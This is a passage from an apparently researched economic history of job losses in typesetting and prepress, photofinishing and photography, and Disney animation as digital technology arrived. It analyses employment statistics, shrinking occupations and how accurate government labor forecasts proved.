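| Average of 2000–2002: 53,300 | Average of 2023–2025: 10,000 | 9.5 |
| 2000: 57,000 | 2025: 6,000 | 7.7 |
| 2001: 61,000 | 2025: 6,000 | 7.2 |
| 2001: 61,000 | 2024: 15,000 | 11.4 |
| 2002: 42,000 | 2024: 15,000 | 14.8 |

Retirement alone cannot explain a decline this fast. Even if employers had hired nobody after 2001, retirement at the end of 40-year careers would have left about 23,000 people in the occupation in 2024, more than twice the actual number. Employers kept hiring, so more people must have left before retirement than this comparison suggests. Some of them will have stayed with the same employer under a new job title.

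The half-life also depends on which occupations are counted. Job printers, who do both the prepress and the press work in small shops, had their own data series until 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2015) shows their number falling from 94,000 in 2000 to 36,000 in 2008. Again using three-year averages, their half-life over that period was just over five years, compared with almost 15 for prepress technicians and seven and a half for the two groups combined.

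The decline was also uneven. Prepress employment fell fastest between about 2010 and 2015, a quarter of a century after PageMaker, when it was shrinking fast enough to halve in under five years. The change of categories around 2010 may account for part of the drop. Printing plants were also adopting equipment that sends pages straight from the computer to the printing plate without film, and more customers were sending files that needed little work.

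Even after two decades of desktop publishing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated how fast the trade would shrink. *Prepress Technicians and Workers* gives 71,000 technicians in 2006, using a wider definition that includes part-timers, and projects a 21% fall by 2016. In the full-time series, average employment was 67% lower in 2015–2017 than in 2005–2007. The two sources count different workers, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

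### Jobs and pay in printing as a whole

Employment in the wider printing industry shrank about half as fast. *Exploring the Effects of Digitization on Employment and Wages* (Merritt and Vilchis-Flores, 2024) puts US employment in printing and its support services at 697,800 in 2002 and 368,100 in 2021, a drop of 47%. At that rate, employment would halve in almost 21 years.

Merritt and Vilchis-Flores attribute the decline to digitization, but their test can't establish that. They fit a straight line to employment over time and find that it slopes downward, as it would whatever the cause. The worst years in their data were 2009, 2010 and 2020, when the industry lost 9%, 10% and 9% of its jobs, so recessions played a part.

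Demand for print was falling too. The Valley News reported that Americans were mailing fewer cards and handing out fewer brochures while better presses increased what the industry could produce. If a company puts its brochure online, the compositor, the press operator and the bookbinder all lose work, even though no machine has taken over their tasks. Some of the fall in prepress employment must have come from this drop in demand. The half-life of nine and a half years therefore measures how fast the occupation shrank from all causes, and typesetting software alone would have shrunk it more slowly.

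Average pay in printing rose 39.5% between 2002 and 2021, compared with 60.4% for all US workers. Consumer prices rose by about half, so printing workers lost purchasing power. Merritt and Vilchis-Flores list annual pay for printing beside national figures that seem to be hourly, judging by their size. Converted to full-time annual pay, those figures imply that printing workers earned about 4% less than the average American worker in 2002 and 16% less in 2021.

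The prepress workers who remained earned a median of $16.01 an hour in May 2006, compared with $13.16 for all production workers. But the prepress figure, like the Linotype wages of 1904, leaves out the people who had lost their jobs.

### From the light table to the screen

In the spring of 1995, ten years after desktop publishing began, six Midwestern printing firms studied by Lewis were still changing over from manual to electronic film assembly. Manual assembly, known as stripping, meant cutting and layering pieces of film on a light table to combine the text, pictures and colors of a page. Lewis interviewed 48 people, most of them at these firms. Lewis had picked the firms to cover a range of stages in the change, so they don't show how far the whole industry had got.

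How the strippers fared depended heavily on their employer. A unionized catalog printer with 700 workers retrained its people in order of seniority, because management did not want to be left with 55-year-olds who had nothing to do. Another unionized firm, with 105 workers, fired many of its strippers and hired people who already knew the software. A third firm chose ten of its workers for retraining based on how much they knew about computers, which caused resentment among those it passed over. A non-union firm founded in 1990 had little to convert and filled its computer jobs largely with young college graduates who had interned there.

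Unions had less influence over the switch to computers than they did over the Linotype. Their control over training had helped members move to the Linotype, but they had lost that control by the 1990s. One shop steward said the union used to run its own schools, with senior members as teachers, but could not keep up with the variety of new programs.

The retraining was hard on experienced workers, although many were glad to have done it. A stripper at the catalog printer compared it to "jumping off a cliff into a fog" and described six months of headaches and lost sleep. A 25-year employee at another firm bought his own computer and practiced at home for hours, partly because he worried that if he failed, the company would hesitate to retrain others. Workers who stayed at the light table had it worst, because they were left making small corrections to pages that had come out of the computer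 wrong.

People in the industry disagreed about how much of the old skill was still useful. The supervisor at the catalog printer, a former stripper himself, thought it was easier to teach computers to a printer than printing to someone who knew computers. A printer knows, for example, that neighboring colors must overlap slightly or a white gap will show whenever the press is out of line. A worker at another firm said that strippers once needed 15 to 20 years of experience, but that anyone could do the job with the new equipment. Both were probably right at the time, but software makers went on to automate much of what the supervisor had in mind, so the printer's advantage did not last.

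One firm's experience indicates how quickly the work could shrink. Two of the 11 people in its prepress department already worked electronically. After two more switched, the department's output per worker doubled. Unless the firm could find twice as many orders, it had more film strippers than it needed.

### Did typographers become graphic designers?

Bessen (2015), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, uses typesetting to argue that computers mostly move people to new kinds of work. He says desktop publishing meant fewer typographers but more graphic designers. The example is popular because graphic design seems an obvious job for the displaced workers to move into.

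Bessen is right about the totals. Webb's column lists about 52,000 employees and 4,000 freelancers in US graphic design in 1987, and 73,000 employees and 90,000 freelancers some 20 years later. That gain of 107,000 is more than twice the 45,000 jobs lost at prepress shops. The early figure for freelancers looks too low, since graphic design did not yet have its own industry code, but the number of employees at design firms alone rose by about 21,000, or 40%.

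Desktop publishing may have caused only part of this growth, because the number of designers was already rising quickly before 1985. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, found that the number of American designers of all kinds rose 75% between 1972 and 1980, from 110,000 to 193,000, while total employment grew by 19%. Growth was slower in the 1990s, when desktop publishing was widespread. The number of designers rose 21%, from 619,000 to 749,000, while the whole labor force grew by 11.5%, according to the Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data*. Both counts include people who design clothes, products and interiors, so the number of graphic designers could have grown at a different rate. Still, the figures suggest that the profession was already expanding for other reasons, such as the growth of advertising, rather than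 being created by new software.

Webb points out that printing lost about 230,000 workers while publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000, and wonders whether this is a coincidence. It probably is, because the loss happened over ten years and the gain over twenty, and commercial printing employed about as many people at the end of those twenty years as at the beginning.

No survey seems to have followed individual typesetters into design, but indirect evidence suggests that few made the move. The strippers who successfully retrained in Lewis's study became electronic prepress workers, in the same buildings and often under the same supervisors. The guaranteed printers in New York stayed where they were until they retired. Women made up 30% of designers in 1980 and 58% in 1998. Broader job categories account for some of that increase, but the share of women would hardly have risen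 so much if large numbers of former union compositors, who were nearly all men, had become designers. Bessen says that the new jobs required "new and different skills". Designers had to decide what a page should look like, rather than make it match someone else's specification as typesetters did.

Design work was also less attractive than the totals suggest. According to Bessen, the median designer's pay had been stagnant for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. Four-fifths of the growth in Webb's figures came from freelancers, who have no guaranteed hours, and his count doesn't separate those who freelance full-time from those who take an occasional job.

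Bessen blames the stagnation on training. Design schools kept teaching print while the work moved to the web and then to phones, and employers would not pay to train people who might leave. A simpler explanation is that cheap software let many more people offer design services, which held down the price of ordinary work and left high fees to designers with a reputation. Bessen's wage data are consistent with both explanations. Better training would help a displaced typesetter if Bessen is right, but it would add to the oversupply of designers if cheap software is the cause.

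The compositor's most direct successor was the desktop publisher, whose job is to lay out pages on a computer. Desktop publishers soon faced the same problem, because writers and designers learned to use the software themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of desktop publishers would fall by 12% between 2020 and 2030, while total US employment grew by 8%.

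## Which photography jobs disappeared when cameras went digital?

Computers took decades to end typesetting as a trade. Photofinishing, the business of developing film and making prints for customers, collapsed much faster once digital cameras became popular. Employment at American photofinishing firms fell from 71,000 in 2000 to 31,900 in 2005. Factories that made film and photographic chemicals also lost most of their jobs, though more slowly. The United States still had about 145,000 photographers in 2025, but most were self-employed, and newspapers had cut many of the better-paid staff jobs.

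### The tasks that cameras and phones took over

With ordinary film, nobody could see a picture until a lab had processed it. *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, a chapter of the Department of Labor's 2004–05 career handbook, describes the workers who did this. Technicians mixed chemical solutions and ran the film through a series of baths to develop and fix the image. Printer operators examined the negatives, set the color controls and checked the finished prints. Other workers retouched pictures by hand. Most of these workers learned on the job, which took from a few hours for some machine operators to several months for airbrush artists.

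Digital cameras made developing unnecessary because they record images electronically. Printing survived at first, but customers took over part of it by choosing pictures at a self-service machine, ordering prints online or using a printer at home. Then phones let people take, view and send a picture on one device, so many pictures were never printed. People took far more photographs, but the extra ones needed no lab work, unlike the extra newspaper pages that kept Linotype operators busy. The people still in the trade work largely at computers. The federal job database O*NET OnLine lists selecting digital images and sending them to a printer as their most important task.

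Digital cameras use no film, so film factories lost demand for their product and for their workers' skill in laying down as many as 24 layers of chemicals on a moving sheet of plastic in the dark. Makers of film cameras also lost much of their advantage. Shih (2016) notes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that a good engineer could buy all the parts of a digital camera and put one together. Smartphones later took over much of the digital camera market.

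Photographers kept most of their tasks, such as finding clients, arranging the lighting, directing the people in the picture and choosing the moment. They no longer had to buy film or wait for a lab, but they took on editing. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* (2005), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of employers, lists "develop negatives" among the tasks a photographer may do. By 2019 the bureau's definition mentioned editing software instead.

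The bigger change for photographers was that more people could compete with them. Every shot on film cost money, and beginners saw their mistakes only after paying for processing. Digital cameras made practice almost free, and phones gave potential clients a usable camera of their own.

### How fast photofinishing firms shrank

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Other Services (Except Public Administration)* (2025) provides a yearly count of everyone who works at photofinishing businesses, including the self-employed:

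| Year | People working at photofinishing firms | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 (peak) | 82,100 | |
| 1994 | 71,500 | −2.3% |
| 1998 | 75,200 | +1.3% |
| 2000 | 71,000 | −2.8% |
| 2003 | 50,600 | −10.7% |
| 2006 | 27,100 | −18.8% |
| 2008 | 23,800 | −6.3% |
| 2010 | 14,600 | −21.7% |
| 2019 | 9,100 | −5.1% |
| 2024 | 6,700 | −5.9% |

Digital cameras can't explain the decline between 1988 and 1994, because hardly any customers had one. The 1990–91 recession probably contributed, and some processing may already have been moving into drugstores and supermarkets, whose workers this series leaves out. Employment then recovered somewhat. Shih, who joined Kodak in mid-1997, recalls that digital photography was just taking off then. The steep losses began about four years later, in 2001.

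Employment fell most in 2005, by 25%. The American economy was growing that year, so a recession was not the cause, but recessions probably affected the timing of other losses. Employment fell by 24% in 2009 and 19% in 2010, after two years of much smaller declines, and another 24% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Each time, almost none of the jobs came back, which suggests that the downturns mainly brought forward losses that would have happened anyway.

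Between 2000 and 2006, photofinishing employment fell fast enough to halve every 4.3 years. From 2000 to 2024, its half-life was seven years, compared with about nine and a half for prepress technicians over nearly the same period. Measured from the 1988 peak, the half-life was ten years, but that figure includes a dozen years before the digital collapse in which little changed.

Photofinishing may have had fewer mid-career job losses than a half-life this short would normally imply. The training was short, almost a quarter of the workers were part-time, and the Department of Labor expected most openings to come from replacing people who left. If a quarter of a firm's workers quit every year, the firm can halve its staff in less than two and a half years just by not hiring. Much of the displacement could therefore have come from firms not refilling jobs when workers left. That would have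 been easier on the workers than what happened to older hand compositors, who had spent decades learning a trade.

### Why the occupation outlasted the labs

Counting photo-processing workers by occupation instead of by type of firm gives a later date for the collapse. The Bureau's employer survey covers these workers wherever they have jobs, but not the self-employed:

| May of | Process workers and machine operators |
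|---|---|
| 2004 | 84,960 |
| 2007 | 71,780 |
| 2011 | 50,570 |
| 2020 | 8,880 |
| 2021 | 5,740 |
| 2023 | 5,770 |

The figures for 2004 and 2007 each combine two occupations that the Bureau later merged. For example, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* (2004) lists 31,610 process workers, who did the more delicate work such as retouching, separately from 53,350 machine operators.

Between 2004 and 2007, photofinishing firms lost 41% of their workers, but the occupation shrank by only 16% because work was moving from labs to stores. About 40% of machine operators, or roughly 22,000 people, worked in retail in 2002. By 2006 the share was about 70%, or 34,000 people, according to the 2008–09 edition of the handbook chapter. Counting only the jobs lost at photofinishing firms in those years would greatly overestimate how many disappeared, since thousands of people were doing similar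 work in drugstores.

The store jobs were temporary. In May 2011, general merchandise, department, and health and personal care stores employed 28,590 of the occupation's 50,570 workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ten years later, the number of these workers in general merchandise stores, including department stores, had fallen from 20,880 to 310. The occupation as a whole lost 89% of its workers between 2011 and 2023, a half-life of 3.8 years, slightly shorter than the 4.3 years for photofinishing firms between 2000 and 2006.

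Some of this drop may come from workers being counted under other job titles. If a store closes its photo counter but keeps a self-service machine, a sales clerk can help customers with it, and the survey counts that person as a sales clerk. Self-employment also matters more than it used to. The careers site Trade Colleges reproduces official figures showing 5,550 employees in the occupation but 11,200 jobs in 2024, with the larger figure coming from the Bureau's projections program, which includes the self-employed. In the projections data, the half-life from 2004 to 2024 is 6.8 years, close to the seven years for photofinishing firms.

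Median pay for the remaining workers rose 56%, from $10.99 an hour in May 2011 to $17.12 in May 2023, while consumer prices rose about 35%. But the stores that dropped out had paid the least, and removing the lowest-paid jobs raises the median even if nobody gets a raise. Average pay at those stores in 2011 ranged from $10.45 to $11.26 an hour, compared with $14.21 in the industry group that includes photofinishing firms.

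### How the government's forecasts turned out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics repeatedly forecast photo-processing employment as it collapsed. The actual employment figures below come from the employer survey for 2011 and from the projections data for later years. The two sources nearly agreed in the mid-2000s, when few photo-processing workers were self-employed.

| Period | Forecast | What happened |
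|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Slower-than-average growth from 82,000 | 50,570 by May 2011, down 38% |
| 2004–2014 | Decline from 86,000 | About 35,000 by 2014, down about 60% (interpolated) |
| 2006–2016 | 73,000 to 40,000, down 45% | 26,900, down 63% |
| 2016–2026 | 26,900 to 22,000, down 18% | 11,200 by 2024, down 58% |
| 2024–2034 | 11,200 to 10,900, down 3% | Not yet known |

The first forecast looked slightly too pessimistic for two years, as the occupation grew from 82,000 in 2002 to 86,000 in 2004 because stores took on more processing. But photofinishing firms had already lost 23% of their workers between 2000 and 2002, before the forecast period began. The decline was visible in the firms' employment figures while the occupation's figures still showed growth.

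The forecasters wrote that professionals and keen amateurs were already switching to digital cameras and that falling prices would bring in more amateurs. But they wrongly expected most casual photographers to stay with film. They were right that many customers would not buy software to edit their own pictures, but this mattered less than they thought because most people were content to look at their pictures unedited.

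The 2006–07 edition, reproduced on the education website Edinformatics, dropped the claim about film and predicted a decline, but its text gave no figure. The 2008–09 edition predicted a "rapid decline" of 45%. Both still assumed that casual photographers would want prints, and predicted that self-service machines would handle much of the work. None of the three editions mentions camera phones. Kodak had better information than almost anyone, but according to Shih, its managers also failed to fully see how digital photography would affect printing.

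Even the 45% forecast implied a half-life of 11.5 years, but the actual half-life was 6.9 years. The next forecast was further off. Stacker's *Jobs expected to shrink the most by 2026* (2018), a ranking based on the Bureau's data, gives a projected fall from 26,900 jobs to 22,000, which implies a half-life of more than 34 years. Over the first eight years, the actual half-life was about six years. The forecasters apparently thought the occupation had already lost most of the jobs it was going to lose.

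The Bureau also underestimated the decline in prepress technicians. It forecast a 21% drop from 2006 to 2016, but Stacker lists 34,600 technicians for 2016, 51% fewer than in 2006.

The Bureau's record across all occupations is better than these examples suggest. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2006–2016 found that the Bureau had correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78% of the time. Photo processing counts as a success by that test, because the Bureau got the direction right. People usually cite occupations like this one because they collapsed, so these examples are a poor guide to the average forecast. But they suggest that when an occupation's main product is disappearing, forecasters can get the direction right and still predict far too slow a decline.

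### Kodak and the film factories

American employment in making photographic film, paper, chemicals and copier toner fell 85% between 2000 and 2024, from 39,093 to 5,767, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025). At that average rate, employment halves in just under nine years. The figures include jobs making copier toner, which has little to do with cameras.

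Kodak, the largest American film maker, built the first digital camera in 1975 and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Shih, who ran its consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, says that senior managers constantly tracked the decline of film, although Kodak is usually cited as a company that failed to notice a new technology. He has a personal interest in defending the managers' record, but his explanation of how film factories worked is useful even if he is wrong about them.

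Film factories were hard to run at a smaller scale. Kodak coated film in rolls 60 inches wide, and every batch had setup costs. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below the output of a single batch. Smaller batches would have cost more per roll, and Kodak could not make several years' supply at once because film expired. If Kodak stopped making a type of film, the photographers who used it had another reason to go digital. For a while, film for movie theaters covered a large part of the factories' fixed costs. When theaters switched to digital projection, Kodak could not cut costs fast enough. A factory with high fixed costs can keep many of its workers through years of falling sales, then lose them quickly.

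Several of Kodak's other troubles were separate from the replacement of film. Stores that developed film had no particular reason to stay loyal to Kodak and often bought paper and chemicals from its Japanese rival, Fuji. Kodak did become a leading seller of digital cameras, but these earned lower profits than film, and smartphones soon destroyed that business too. Kodak then spent heavily on inkjet printers but failed in a market where HP, Canon and Epson were already well established.

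Kodak spun off its chemicals division, Eastman Chemical, in 1994. This removed workers from its payroll without putting them out of work, so the fall in Kodak's total headcount overstates how many people digital cameras displaced. Eastman Chemical became a major industrial supplier, and Fuji successfully applied its knowledge of chemistry and coating to other materials, so some of the skills used to make film were evidently still valuable. But few of Kodak's film workers could move into its digital business, and Shih writes that most of them knew they lacked the right skills for it.

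### Photographers after the digital camera

The number of photographers on payrolls fell only modestly. Employers had 58,260 in May 2005, 50,620 in May 2019 and 53,630 in May 2023. The latest handbook chapter from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Photographers* (August 2026), counts 145,000 photographers in 2025, 67% of them self-employed, which leaves about 48,000 employees, 18% fewer than in 2005. At that rate, the number of employees would take about 70 years to halve.

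Here the Bureau's forecasters instead overestimated the loss of staff jobs. Vault cites a projection that the total number of photographers would fall by 6% through 2028, while the number of self-employed photographers would rise by 10%. If self-employment was about as common then as it is now, the projection implied that more than a third of staff jobs would disappear. By 2025 the number of staff photographers was only about 5% lower than in 2019.

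Pay for employees also held up. Their median wage rose 71%, from $12.55 an hour in May 2005 to $21.47 in May 2025, while consumer prices rose by about 65%. The 2025 median was 12% below the median for all American workers. Pay among employees did not become more unequal, as it might have if a few stars had captured the market. Photographers near the top of the range earned about 3.5 times as much per hour as those near the bottom in 2005, and about three times as much in 2025.

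### Newspapers cut their photographers

Newspapers and broadcasters offered some of the best photography jobs. In May 2005, photographers at newspaper, book and directory publishers averaged $17.90 an hour, compared with $13.83 in the industry group that includes most studios. Those publishers and broadcasters together employed about 10,200 photographers. The share in the 2026 handbook works out to about 5,800 in publishing, broadcasting and other content businesses. The categories don't match exactly, but the loss is too big for differing definitions to explain.

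*At newspapers, photographers feel the brunt of job cuts* (Anderson, 2013) reports figures from a yearly census of American newsrooms. The number of photographers, artists and videographers fell 43% between 2000 and 2012, from 6,171 to 3,493, while the number of reporters and writers fell 32%.

Reporters make a rough comparison group, because they worked for the same struggling newspapers. By this measure, about three-quarters of the fall among visual staff was part of the industry's general decline, and the other 11 percentage points were specific to them. Most of that gap opened from 2010 through 2012, when visual staff numbers fell by 18% and reporter numbers by 6%. Calculated from these percentages, the earlier declines were about 31% for visual staff and 28% for reporters. Newspaper photographers had already been using digital cameras for years by 2010, so the spread of smartphones and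 social media, which Anderson also names, is a likelier cause of the extra losses.

In May 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* laid off its entire photography department of 28 people. *The Photography Business*, an overview by the Digital Public Library of America, says the newspaper planned to have reporters take pictures with iPhones. This makes reporters an imperfect comparison group, because being able to take pictures may have helped some of them keep their jobs. An official of the National Press Photographers Association told Anderson that some of the photographers who lost their jobs were veterans with relatively high salaries, so dismissing them could save newspapers more money.

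### Cheap stock photographs

Magazines, advertisers and other businesses often license an existing picture, known as a stock photograph, instead of hiring someone to take a new one. Traditional agencies could charge hundreds of dollars for a license. The website iStockphoto, which opened in 2000, let amateurs sell their pictures for as little as a dollar. Getty Images, one of the largest traditional agencies, bought iStockphoto in 2006.

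Lower prices brought in customers who would never have paid for a picture before, such as small businesses and bloggers. However, the extra demand created much less work than cheap typesetting had, because a thousand companies can use the same photograph of a handshake. A photographer whose license price fell from $300 to $1 needed 300 times as many sales to earn the same income, while competing with hobbyists who didn't depend on the money.

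The people who lost income this way are hard to find in official figures. Federal occupation counts group stock photographers with wedding, portrait and news photographers. Most people who sold stock pictures were self-employed, so their losses would not have appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage figures, which cover only employees. The same limitation will affect later evidence on stock photographs, because the Bureau now expects AI-generated images to replace some of them.

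### How a steady headcount can hide losses

Suppose a town has ten photographers, all with staff jobs that pay $40,000 a year. Six lose their jobs and leave photography. Six hobbyists buy digital cameras and start part-time businesses that earn them $15,000 a year each. The town still has ten photographers, but their total income has fallen from $400,000 to $250,000 and their median income from $40,000 to $15,000. The federal wage survey still reports a median of $40,000 because it covers only the four remaining employees.

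Parts of this example match the record. Staff jobs in the better-paid media industries fell sharply, two-thirds of photographers work for themselves, and part-time work is common. Vault reports that digital cameras made it easier to enter the field and that there are far more photographers than positions. But staff jobs actually declined much less than in the example, and the federal figures don't show what self-employed photographers earn. Typical income across the whole occupation may plausibly have fallen, but the steady median for employees can't confirm that or rule it out.

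Job security is easier to judge. Staff photographers earn a regular salary and usually use their employer's equipment, while self-employed photographers must find clients, buy their own cameras and go without income when bookings are slow. Some prefer to work that way, but a laid-off newspaper photographer who starts photographing weddings has lost a steady job even if the official count of photographers stays the same.

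The Bureau expects the total number of photographers to fall by only about 1% between 2025 and 2035. Its forecast depends on growth in self-employment, as more amateurs start charging for their pictures.

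## What happened to animators when production became digital?

Animation lost whole crafts, but the number of people in the business grew, whereas photofinishing lost most of its workers for good. Around 1960 a photocopier replaced the women who traced drawings in ink. Software took over coloring and camera work at Disney around 1990, and by 2004 computer-generated films had ended most hand-drawn work at the big American feature studios. Yet The Animation Guild (2009) reports that active membership of Hollywood's animation union rose from about 700 in the late 1980s to 2,945 in November 2009.

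The record for animation is much thinner than for typesetting or photography. It consists mostly of Disney's history, union counts and people's memories. Federal statistics combine animators with special effects artists.

### The hand-drawn production line

Disney's first feature, *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937), employed more than 750 artists. The reference publisher EBSCO gives numbers for the main jobs:

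| Job | Workers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Layout artists | 20 | Planned the setting and framing of each scene |
| Background artists | 25 | Painted the scenery |
| Animators | 32 | Drew the key poses of each movement |
| Assistants | 102 | Broke down and cleaned up the animators' drawings |
| In-betweeners | 107 | Drew the stages between the key poses |
| Special-effects animators | 65 | Drew water, storms and similar effects |
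| Inkers and painters | 158 | Traced the drawings onto clear sheets and colored them |

Inkers traced the lines onto the front of clear sheets called cels, and painters filled in the colors on the back. Checkers then matched the cels to their backgrounds, and camera operators photographed them one frame at a time.

Only 32 of the 509 people on this list were animators. Another 367, or 72%, were assistants, in-betweeners, inkers and painters, who turned the animators' drawings into finished cels. Most of the people listed therefore did work that a machine might take over without having to create the characters' performances.

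Ink and paint was slow, exacting work. Zohn (2010) reports in *Coloring the Kingdom* that each woman finished 8 to 10 cels an hour, so a department of 100 could complete less than a minute of film a day. Trainees worked for months without pay, and the studio hired three people from one class of 60. The starting wage was $16 a week. Disney rarely let women become animators, so inkers had few other jobs to move to within the studio if their own work disappeared.

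### Photocopying replaces the inkers

Disney adapted a Xerox machine to copy pencil drawings straight onto cels. Smithsonian magazine's *How 'One Hundred and One Dalmatians' Saved Disney* describes trials on a few short films, including one from 1960, before the studio copied all of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961) this way. Disney thus went from trials to full use in only a year or two. It kept the process until 1989.

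Almost all of Disney's inkers lost their jobs. Phyllis Craig, who worked in the department, remembered the company keeping only two or three (*In Her Own Words*, Korkis 2019, Cartoon Research). It offered the others places on the Xerox crew, and those who had painted before could return to painting. Joyce Carlson, an inker for 16 years, recalled in the same article that "they showed me the door". She turned down painting and became a model maker in Disney's theme-park division, where a few other inkers also found work. She said inkers could always get jobs at outside ink-and-paint services, which suggests that other studios did not all switch at once. Neither woman says how many people Disney laid off.

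The timing makes it hard to attribute every job loss to the machine. *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) cost $6 million and earned little more than $5 million, and The Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians* reports that Walt Disney cut the animation staff significantly afterwards. *Disney's Ink and Paint Department* (2016), a blog post that cites no source for its figures, reports that the staff fell from more than 500 people to 75. Those figures, even if correct, include animators and painters as well as inkers.

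Painters are a rough comparison group, because they faced the same drop in production but the copier did not do their work. Some painters stayed while nearly all the inkers left, which is good evidence that the copier displaced the inkers. But the copier may also have saved other jobs. Disney's managers were discussing whether to close the animation studio when the film's art director proposed copying the drawings to save money.

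### Television work goes abroad

Hollywood animation's next large job losses came from outsourcing and had little to do with new technology. During the 1970s, television studios began sending animation to cheaper subcontractors in other countries. The Animation Guild's *The ’50s through the ’90s* describes a 1979 strike that won a guarantee that studios would employ local workers before sending work elsewhere. The union lost a ten-week strike over the same issue in 1982, and the studios then sent virtually all television animation and ink-and-paint work overseas. Union membership fell to 800 in 1987.

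Computers were at first a possible way to keep this work in the United States. Marc Levoy developed a system for coloring and combining drawings as a student at Cornell University, and Wallace (1981) reported that it and a similar system in New York had cut costs. Hanna-Barbera, the studio behind *The Flintstones* and *Scooby-Doo*, adopted Levoy's system because labor costs had brought it close to ending American production. Levoy's *1976 Charles Goodwin Sands Memorial Medal* says that the union did not believe this explanation and disliked the prospect of computers, and that this contributed to the 1982 strike. The union's history mentions only outsourcing. Both grievances could have been real, since members stood to lose work to either computers or outsourcing.

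At its peak in the late 1980s, Hanna-Barbera's digital coloring system handled only a third of the studio's yearly American production. The studio used it until 1996, when even computerized production had become too expensive in Los Angeles, and the system went to a studio in Taiwan. Digital coloring may have delayed some outsourcing, but it did not prevent it.

### Disney stops painting cels

Disney took longer to start switching to digital production but finished much faster. Levoy and his adviser had tried to interest its feature studio in computers in the late 1970s, but several veteran animators from the 1930s wanted nothing to do with them. Those men had retired by the mid-1980s. In 1986 Disney hired Pixar, then a young computer graphics company, to help build the Computer Animation Production System (CAPS).

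Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital* recounts how Disney used CAPS for one shot in *The Little Mermaid* (1989) and then for all of *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990), although the software was slow and unfinished. Disney never made another feature with painted cels. Other studios took roughly 15 more years to give them up. Digital coloring took about 25 years to go from the first working systems to general use, even though Disney switched in a single film.

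The journalist Barbara Robertson toured the department for a 1994 magazine article, which Ong (1995) reposted in *Some info on Disney's CAPS system*. Animators still drew on paper and background artists still painted. Staff scanned the drawings, and painters chose colors on a screen and filled in each area. The software combined the layers and sent the finished frames to a film recorder, so camera operators had nothing left to photograph. Disney still painted cels by hand only to sell them in galleries.

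At least some painters kept their jobs. Robertson met Carmen Sanderson, who had joined Disney straight from high school in 1945 and was now inking and painting on a computer. The article does not include the number of painters or camera operators Disney had before and after CAPS, so nobody can calculate displacement from it.

Job losses may not have been large, because Disney spent the savings on more elaborate pictures. *The Little Mermaid* had only three shots in which the camera appears to move through several layers of artwork, because the studio could not afford more. *The Lion King* (1994) had hundreds. Main characters could be outlined in 10 or 12 colors, and artists could create a new set of colors for every scene. A member of the CAPS team said that Disney's films ended up costing about as much as before. Because each task was cheaper, the studio wanted more of it, much as cheap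 typesetting led newspapers to add pages.

### The boom and bust in hand-drawn films

Disney's animation staff grew rapidly while CAPS was taking over the coloring, then shrank even faster. The figures below come from the union's history and from press reports:

| Date | People in Disney's animation division |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 125 |
| 1995 | 1,500 |
| 1998 or 1999 (peak) | 2,200 |
| Spring 2001 | About 2,000 |
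| January 2004 | 600 |

Demand caused the growth. *The Lion King* earned more than $1 billion in profit, and other Hollywood companies opened hand-drawn units to compete. One of them, DreamWorks, was co-founded by a former head of Disney's film studio, who recruited heavily from Disney's animators. Union leader Tom Sito told the Los Angeles Times that journeyman animators' pay had risen from $1,500 a week to nearly $3,000 (*Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation*).

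Pixar released *Toy Story*, the first computer-animated feature, in 1995. Artists on such films build a digital model of each character and pose it like a puppet, and software calculates the finished image. Audiences preferred the new films. By 2005, Pixar's *The Incredibles* had earned nearly as much as Disney's last eight animated films combined, according to a New York Times story in the Taipei Times (2005).

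Disney began cutting jobs and pay before it gave up hand drawing. In spring 2001 it told its 71 animators in Burbank, California, that 38 of them would stay once the current film was finished. It also planned to cut 23 of 41 layout artists and more than 30 of 127 clean-up artists. It told department heads that everyone would take a pay cut of 30% to 50% when contracts expired. The company said its films had become so expensive that it lost money on one that grossed $100 million.

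The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts* reported that Disney had cut 500 animation jobs by March 2002 and planned to cut up to 265 more. In April 2003, the head of the animation division told more than 525 employees that Disney would stop making hand-drawn films for the foreseeable future. Disney closed its studios in Paris and Tokyo, and on January 12, 2004, it closed the one in Orlando, Florida, eliminating about 250 jobs. Deseret News' *Disney closes Orlando animation studio* reported that 600 animation staff remained, all in Burbank.

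From the peak to January 2004, the division's staff shrank with a half-life of between two and a half and three years. That is shorter than the 3.8 years for photo-processing workers after 2011, but it describes one company cutting staff after a boom. Workers who leave a company can find the same job at a rival, which is much harder when the whole occupation is shrinking. Even after the cuts, Disney had almost five times as many people in animation as in 1985.

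The timing of the cuts shows roughly how many came from the switch to computers. Disney had made or announced up to 765 of the 1,600 cuts, nearly half, more than a year before it abandoned hand drawing. High salaries and weak films explain many of these early cuts. These causes can't be fully separated from the switch, though, because competition from computer-animated hits was one reason the hand-drawn films did badly. Disney was also sending some work abroad (a studio in Australia animated *The Jungle Book 2*) and moving from permanent staff to hiring for each film.

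Hollywood features as a whole took eight or nine years after *Toy Story* to change from hand-drawn to computer-generated production. But the Animation Guild (2008) noted that its members' television work, mostly the planning done before animation begins, was still largely hand-drawn, although they now did much of the drawing on a screen.

### How many artists moved to computers?

Disney set aside $1 million in 2002 to retrain hand-drawn artists, or about $770 for each of its 1,300 employees in Burbank. The following year it offered a six-month "CG boot camp". The union organized its own classes, partly funded by a federal grant, and trained 800 members in software for image editing, 3D animation and compositing. But the union's business representative, Steve Hulett, told Animation World Network in *From Pencils to Pixels* that studios eventually laid off hundreds of the traditional artists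 who had been offered these classes.

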